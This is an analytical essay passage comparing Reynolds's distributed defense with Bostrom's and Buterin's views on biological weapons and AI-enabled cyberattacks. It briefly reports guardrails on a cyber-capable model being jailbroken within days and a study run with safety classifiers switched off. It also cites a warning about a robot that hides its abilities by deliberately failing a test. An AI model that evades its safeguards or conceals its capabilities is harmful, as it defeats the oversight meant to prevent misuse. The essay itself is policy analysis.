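Reynolds is much more optimistic about nanotechnology in the ninth chapter of *An Army of Davids*, which came out the same year. In excerpts printed in the Foresight Institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power*, he accepts that individuals and small groups will one day hold powers that only nation-states once had, but he expects a world where everyone has the technology to be safer than one where a government monopolizes it. He thinks such a world would be rich, and that spreading power so widely would make abuse by any small group, or even by a government, less threatening.

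Widespread ownership might work against a tyrant, or against an attacker whom others can identify and respond to. With a weapon that spreads unseen, however, more owners may mean more chances for one of them to use it. Wealth may well reduce the number of people who want to use such a weapon, but Reynolds himself assumes that an attack takes very few people.

### The window of vulnerability

Reynolds's best argument for speed is that limits on research could delay the constructive uses of a technology that would later contain its dangerous ones. The Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes his early reply to Joy for the website IntellectualCapital.com, in which he argued that dangerous uses may have the advantage while a technology is young. Delaying the constructive uses would lengthen the "window of vulnerability", the time between the arrival of a destructive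 technology and the arrival of a defense against it.

Reynolds returned to the idea in *Popular Mechanics*. He wrote that people had war rockets before missile interceptors, and biological warfare before antibiotics. Slower progress would lengthen the time between a weapon and the defense against it, so he concluded, "Faster, please." Peterson, in *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*, called this counterintuitive but possibly right.

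A defense sometimes exists before the weapon. Doctors had a smallpox vaccine well over a century before Biopreparat existed. Smallpox became more attractive as a weapon after vaccination had eradicated the disease and routine vaccination stopped, which left most people without immunity. So a society can become vulnerable again if it stops maintaining a defense, and faster research does not solve that problem.

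When a weapon comes before its defense, faster research can shorten the gap between them. In a hypothetical example, the weapon arrives in year 10 and its defense in year 20 at the present pace of research. If all research goes twice as fast, they arrive in years 5 and 10, and the gap shrinks from ten years to five. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Invented case | Weapon | Defense | Gap |
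|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
| Weapons research twice as fast, defensive research a quarter faster | Year 5 | Year 16 | 11 years |
| All research twice as fast, but testing and manufacture take a fixed 10 of the defense's 20 years | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 years |
| Only defensive research twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 10 | None |

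Reynolds's result depends on both kinds of research speeding up by similar amounts. If weapons research doubles its pace in this example, defensive research has to speed up by a third just to keep the gap from growing. There is no general reason to expect similar speedups, since the defender may have to prepare for many methods of attack while the attacker may need only one that works.

Testing and manufacture are a bigger problem in medicine, where they take up much of the development time. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the release of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Faster laboratory research could have saved only a few days. An attacker doesn't need to run clinical trials, so a general speed-up in research may help attackers more than defenders.

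The danger also depends on how many people can attack during the gap. Suppose 100 people could do so in each year of the ten-year gap, which makes 1,000 person-years of opportunity. If faster research halves the gap but cheaper equipment and wider training raise the number of people to 300, the total rises to 1,500. Defensive research itself trains some of these people, and if the Justice Department was right about Ivins, one of them carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

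Drexler thought this consideration favored speed. In a statement to Foresight's members reported in KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology* (2001), he argued that as the world waited, its general infrastructure would improve and a dangerous project would become smaller and easier to hide. He wanted to develop the technology while it was still difficult and expensive. The first to develop it would then probably be large organizations that others can watch. But his argument works only if the defense is ready before the price falls, and an early breakthrough may bring the price down sooner.

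The last row of the table has the best result, which is roughly the goal of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc program to speed up defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones. Relinquishment would produce an equally good result if it worked, because the weapon would never exist. The dispute between Reynolds and Joy therefore depends on whether a ban would hold, which the arithmetic can't show.

### Can small groups get such weapons?

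All of this assumes that technology is bringing such weapons within reach of small groups. In October 2006 a writer at the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most technology regulation, argued that people believe this because they generalize from consumer electronics. Telephones and computers became small, cheap and easy to use because companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars making them so, for customers who wanted them. Nobody had made that kind of investment in nuclear weapons. Private companies had invested in chemistry and biology, the writer conceded, but large firms still did the production and had no reason to make it suitable for individuals. The writer concluded that effective chemical and biological weapons were nearly as hard for individuals to obtain as they had been 50 years earlier.

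This is a good objection to any claim that all technologies get cheaper on their own. It is weaker for biology than for nuclear weapons, because medicine and industry want cheaper and easier biological tools. Wittes cites the Princeton bioterrorism expert Christopher Chyba, who compared the spread of gene synthesis to the spread of computing power. Schneier (2006) had made a similar point that March in *Bioterrorism*, predicting that government laboratories would be able to use techniques then beyond them in five or ten years, and that those techniques would then get cheaper and easier.

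Attackers still need skill to use cheaper tools. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put great effort into biological weapons in the early 1990s without causing mass casualties, and its best-known attack used a chemical, sarin. Wittes wrote in 2010 that no state, group or individual had yet succeeded in a mass-casualty biological attack. He attributed this luck partly to the attackers' lack of technical sophistication, an obstacle that AI might remove.

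In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modeled on the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

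AI may still have helped a little. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because later models and more practiced users might do better.

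Later models have reached a level that worries their makers. In September, the AI company Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5. The card treats the model as having reached the company's threshold for capabilities relating to the synthesis of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for novel weapons. It cites failures that limit how well the model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic released the model with expanded biological safeguards.

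These findings are compatible because the trial measured what beginners achieved in the lab with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic assessed a much newer model's capabilities and the safeguards it needs. Neither is evidence that an untrained person can now build a biological weapon, though the trial provides little reassurance about models released a year later.

The more worrying user may be someone who already has training. That same month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). For now, the super-empowered individual in biology looks more like Ivins, as the Justice Department described him, than like Vinge's "anyone having a bad hair day". This means there are fewer potential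 attackers, and that colleagues, suppliers and technology companies are better placed to notice one than the general public.

### Who has to provide security?

In 2010, Wittes agreed with Reynolds that broad restrictions on research would be foolish, because they would hamper people working on cures far more than people planning attacks. Of the preventive measures he considered, he thought the most promising was a combination of licensing, equipment that blocks the making of dangerous sequences, monitoring of its use, and checks on users who raise suspicion. He called this "more than a little creepy" and expected determined people to get around it. Of the 32,742 background checks the FBI had already completed for work with dangerous agents, only 208, or about 0.6%, had led to restrictions.

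Because no government measure seemed sufficient, he concluded that security would become a "distributed application", a computing term for a program that many networked machines run together. Companies, universities and individual researchers would provide much of the protection. They include most of the people who understand the technology, and they are close enough to the work to notice when something is wrong. Government would pay for research into vaccines and treatments, set priorities, coordinate, and carry out some intrusive surveillance.

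This is distributed defense, which Wittes accepted reluctantly. He favored a strong executive and found the loss of the government's monopoly on security "scary". To him, "Power to the people!" had always suggested gridlock at best and mob rule at worst. His reluctance makes his support for Reynolds's general idea more persuasive than another libertarian's would be. But the defenders he describes are mostly specialists, and he gives the state more to do than Reynolds's slogan suggests.

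Like Reynolds, Wittes was hopeful because well-meaning people vastly outnumber attackers. Their numbers help more with research than with detection, since many laboratories can each contribute to a vaccine, but an honest scientist can expose a secret project only by happening to be near it. Wittes describes one case in which someone was near enough to notice. Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria from a private company under false pretenses. An employee there became concerned and contacted the Centers for Disease Control, and the authorities searched Harris's home and car.

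Wittes ends with a childhood memory of New York in the 1970s. A young man snatched a woman's purse on Columbus Avenue, and perhaps ten men, including Wittes's father, chased him for ten blocks and held him for the police. The men had all seen the theft, so they knew whom to chase. A scientist who suspects a colleague may have seen only an odd order or heard an evasive answer, and could easily accuse an innocent person, as Reddit's users did. Wittes acknowledges that the model would be hard to extend to biology, and he considers the culture of science, which "does not tend to think in security terms", one of the most daunting obstacles.

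## What does the argument imply for the misuse of AI?

In his recent writing on AI, Reynolds worries more about it charming people in general than about what attackers will do with it. In February 2026 he published a Substack essay asking whether the singularity had arrived, meaning the point at which technology has changed society so much that earlier predictions are of little use. HotAir's *Is The Singularity Here?* (2026) reprints the opening, in which he concedes that nanotechnology is not arriving "nearly as quickly as hoped" but says that AI has advanced further than anyone expected, except perhaps the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A hostile blog post, *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed*, quotes his conclusion that bots don't have to be brilliant to manipulate humans, because people "aren't all that hard to fool."

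Reynolds (2026) made the case at more length in *Seductive AI*, a 48-page book published in May. He argued that people have braced for a violent overlord but may get a pleasant one that anticipates their needs and ends up thinking for them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Review of Seductive AI* (2026), the book covers sexbots more attractive than any human, digital companions, and chatbots that flatter their users.

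This fits badly with his older argument. After September 11 he counted on citizens to adapt as fast as their attackers. More recently he told The Blaze that "year after year, the machines get better and people stay about the same", and he called people's ability to see through manipulation "a flat line". The passengers of Flight 93 knew they were under attack and had only to learn its purpose, but someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may never notice that anything is wrong. Reason's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robot That Passes the Turing Test* (2021) repeats an earlier warning from Reynolds that the robot to fear is the one that hides its abilities by deliberately failing the test of whether it can pass for human.

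Citizens have defeated a deception before. Reynolds said in the same interview that critics could once browbeat the media into correcting mistakes. His interviewer, Christian Toto, gave the example of the bloggers who challenged Dan Rather's 2004 CBS report on George W. Bush's National Guard service. CBS later said it could not prove the documents behind the report were authentic. The bloggers succeeded because millions of people had seen the same broadcast and anyone could examine the documents, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private and there is no crowd to check it.

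The crowd may also become less independent. In August Reynolds gave the chatbot Grok a link to his archive of columns and asked what he should write about that day and what he should argue. Grok offered three topics, according to an excerpt from his account in Welborn (2026), *In Which I Am Replaced By A Robot. Maybe*. If many people took their opinions from the same few models, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a large public would be a weaker check than its size suggests.

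### His remedies for AI

Reynolds's main proposal in *Seductive AI* is that AI companies should owe their users a fiduciary duty, as lawyers do to their clients. They would have to act in the user's interest and in good faith, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences. A company would be liable for its chatbot's breaches as if an employee had committed them. This partly fits his preference for dispersed action, because any injured user could sue without waiting for a regulator. But Jeffrey Folks, who reviewed the book for the University Bookman, noted that nobody has settled whether chatbot makers could claim something like the immunity that Section 230 gives websites for what their users post.

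A fiduciary duty would do little about misuse, because the company owes it to the user, not to the people the user might attack. The law could add a duty to third parties, as it forbids lawyers to help clients commit crimes, but that would be a separate rule and would need its own justification.

Reynolds also hopes that people will take more pride in being human. He sees the beginnings of this in people vandalizing technology companies' billboards and abusing delivery robots. These vandals are the closest thing in the book to a pack, and they have the same weakness as Reddit's hunt for the Boston bombers, because nobody checks their judgment before they act. Michael Rosen, the Washington Examiner's reviewer, thought such acts were hardly praiseworthy and mentioned the Molotov cocktail attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

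RealClearPolitics' *Regulation, 'Guidance' and AI's Real Threat to Humanity* (2026) includes a one-line summary of Reynolds's November 23 New York Post column: there is no ghost in the machine, and the people behind it are the ones to worry about. Those people could include criminals who use AI as well as companies that build it. But neither his reviewers nor his interviewer reports him asking citizens to detect or resist people who use AI as a weapon, so applying distributed defense to AI misuse goes beyond his argument in these works. Still, his premise lends itself to that extension. In *An Army of Davids* he expected individuals to hold powers "once thought available only to nation-states, superheroes, or gods". Two other writers have started from much the same expectation and reached opposite conclusions.

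### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in 2019. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't uninvent a technology.

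His main example is an imagined history in which physicists discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electric current. Governments could hardly have banned all three. Some people would have wanted to use the weapon out of ideology, hatred or madness, and they would have started destroying cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post on GreaterWrong, quotes the hypothesis. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose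 destruction. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

The policing would have to be nearly perfect, as a hypothetical example shows. If one person in a million would use a nuclear weapon that was easy to make, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. Police who stopped 99% of them would leave 80, each able to destroy a city. A success rate of one in seven, like that of armed citizens against shooters, would be far too low.

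Bostrom considers restricting dangerous research and reducing the number of people with destructive motives, but doubts that either would be enough. The remaining options are preventive policing to stop individuals, and global governance to deal with conflicts between states and with states that fail to police their own territory. As an extreme illustration, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers respond within minutes. AI could add to the threat by giving dangerous expertise to people who lack it, but it could also make watching everyone affordable.

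The economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is moving the world toward easy mass destruction and stressed the dangers of relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue regardless. The small number of would-be destroyers is only modestly reassuring, because Bostrom's argument requires very few of them. Hanson's worry about governance is harder to answer. Surveillance that let a government intercept any private act would reduce one global risk but create another, because the government could also crush any opposition. If the wrong people took control of it, nobody outside would be left to correct them.

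Bostrom was aware of this danger, and he did not recommend building the panopticon now. Hanson's post quotes him as saying, "It is not a primary purpose of this paper to argue VWH is true." Nor does he advocate stopping technology. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he argued that people now alive could rationally accept considerable risk to get the benefits of very advanced AI, since without it they will all die of other causes. He favored moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He was addressing a different question from misuse by individuals, so he was not withdrawing the vulnerable world hypothesis.

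Reynolds agrees with Bostrom that technology can empower individual attackers. He also shares Bostrom's reliance on states to some extent, and in 2001 he called for governments to police nanotechnology. But he disagrees with Bostrom about concentrated power, which he considered more dangerous than widespread access to technology.

### Buterin's case for better shields

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defense and decentralization. He argued that technology has done enormous good, so delaying it does harm, but that AI may be an exception, dangerous enough to threaten humanity. He thought it would also be dangerous to give one trusted organization control of AI. Some technologies make defense easier relative to attack, and people tend to be freer and safer where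 defense is easy. Markets won't reliably favor those technologies, so he argued that governments, donors and engineers should deliberately advance them.

His examples include vaccines, air filtering, secure hardware and software with a mathematical proof of its security. Most of these work without anyone having to decide who the good people are. Clean indoor air protects everyone in the room, whether a virus came from nature or a laboratory. He also praised Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, which would have been a useful filter for Reddit's accusations.

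d/acc depends on being able to favor defense over attack, and that is difficult when the same tool serves both. A program that finds holes in software helps whoever runs it. There is also the question of time, because very capable AI might arrive before the defenses do. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin took the problem of time seriously. He proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he was willing to consider controls on industrial-scale AI chips that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The chips would keep running only while several international bodies approved every week. A switch like that is global governance, so under enough pressure the program of decentralized defense moves some way toward Bostrom.

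Buterin has since continued to favor dispersed power. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), he presented d/acc as a way to make a world with many centers of power safer, so that people have less reason to accept a single dominant one. He is especially hopeful about software. In a July 2025 reply to the forecast *AI 2027*, he predicted that rapid progress in AI would eventually favor defenders in cybersecurity, because they can use the same models as attackers to find and fix their own bugs.

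Reynolds and Buterin both distrust a monopoly on powerful technology and want defenses sooner. But Reynolds wrote "Faster, please" about research in general, whereas Buterin wants some kinds of research to move faster than others, which deals better with the window of vulnerability. The resemblance is not evidence that Reynolds influenced Buterin or Bostrom.

### A leak before the patch

Buterin's prediction about software got a serious test in autumn 2026. On October 21 the PHP project issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws in its programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), word leaked early, and many people feared that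 attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

Only part of the defense was distributed. Independent researchers found the holes and countless site operators had to install the fixes, but one project wrote those fixes. No authority could have ordered all those operators to act. But they could not have written their own fixes, and they needed one source they trusted to tell them which code was safe.

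Ordinary operators could not see the danger until specialists pointed it out. In the sniper case, a leak helped because a motorist who heard the license plate could act on it at once. A leak about an unpatched flaw is much less useful to the public. Before the fix existed, an operator could do little except restrict the site or take it offline, while an attacker who heard the rumor could start looking for the flaw with the same kind of AI model that the researchers had used. Reynolds's general advice to tell the public more therefore needs the qualification that information helps defenders most when they can already act on it.

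There was a little time to respond. Large organizations with staff on call could limit access while they waited. A shopkeeper with an old website built by a relative may not have heard about the flaw that week, and abandoned sites had nobody to update them. Installing an update usually takes little skill, so this case meets the condition that untrained people can do something useful, provided that specialists have done the hard part. Hosting companies can also help by updating many customers' sites at once, which makes them another small center inside the distributed system.

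It is harder to say whether the harm stays local. One break-in hurts mainly that site and its users, though an attacker can also use a captured server to attack others. But a vast number of sites had the same flaw. If ten million sites were vulnerable and operators fixed 95% of them within a week, half a million would remain. The owners who updated would be well protected, but the fixes would hardly hinder a criminal who doesn't care which sites he attacks.

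The result so far is mildly encouraging for Buterin, because defenders using AI found the flaws and released a fix before any known mass attack. But only five days have passed without reports of mass exploitation, and quiet intrusions may have gone unreported. Finding flaws faster also doesn't speed up installing the fix, which was the slow part here. Bostrom's policing would have added little, since the attackers could be in any country and the operators could patch the vulnerability themselves, which also means it was not a black ball.

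### Who got Mythos?

Anthropic had tried another approach in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

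One of the discoveries suggests that large numbers of defenders are not enough on their own. The model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Eric Raymond, who drew a confident lesson from September 11, also popularized the maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." OpenBSD's code was public all that time, so many well-intentioned people could have looked for the flaw, but they apparently lacked the skill or patience to find it before the model did.

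On June 9, Anthropic tried to separate the safe uses from the dangerous ones by releasing Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails meant to prevent cyberattacks. People got around the guardrails within days, as Schneier reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Three days after the release, the US government classified the model as a dangerous munition and barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The order therefore took a useful tool away from American defenders, though it wasn't meant to affect them. Reynolds had predicted much the same of a ban on nanotechnology. The shutdown did not last, and by December a successor, Fable 5.2, was available to the public.

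Schneier also thought that other companies' models had largely caught up with Mythos. If so, restricting it achieves little. The PHP audits support him, since the researchers used models from two of Anthropic's competitors. But those audits came six months after Mythos, and a six-month lead helps if defenders use it well. A repaired browser protects people who never had access to the model that found the flaw. The benefit depends on how many repairs the partners completed and how many users installed them, rather than on how long Anthropic restricted the model.

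Ian Duncan, a software engineer, made a broader objection in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026). He agreed that cheap AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure is a real danger, but he accused a handful of companies of using fear of it to control access and lock everyone else out. His complaint is close to Reynolds's dislike of shepherds. Under Project Glasswing, a private company decided who counted as a defender, and a small project outside the chosen group had to hope that someone inside would look at its code. But Reynolds's 2003 article on nanotechnology listed export controls and limits on access among the possible tools, so a short restriction that ends when the repairs are done is compatible with what he wrote.

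Restricted access was not meant to meet all the conditions for citizen defense. It lets selected specialists see flaws and gives them time to act, while the public has no role until an update arrives. Its failures also spread, because a trick that gets past the guardrails works for anyone who learns it.

The opposite policy is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an industry letter against restricting such models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign, and considers Anthropic's stated opposition to a ban hollow. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI, but they also make it impossible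 to keep the AI from criminals.

Reynolds has long preferred a world where everyone has the technology, and software is the best case for that view. A programmer with a capable model can search a program for holes before releasing it, and copying a fix costs almost nothing. In biology, nobody can send an update to eight billion immune systems. A company that runs its own model can at least cut off a suspicious user, as Anthropic did with the scientists it blocked in September, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.
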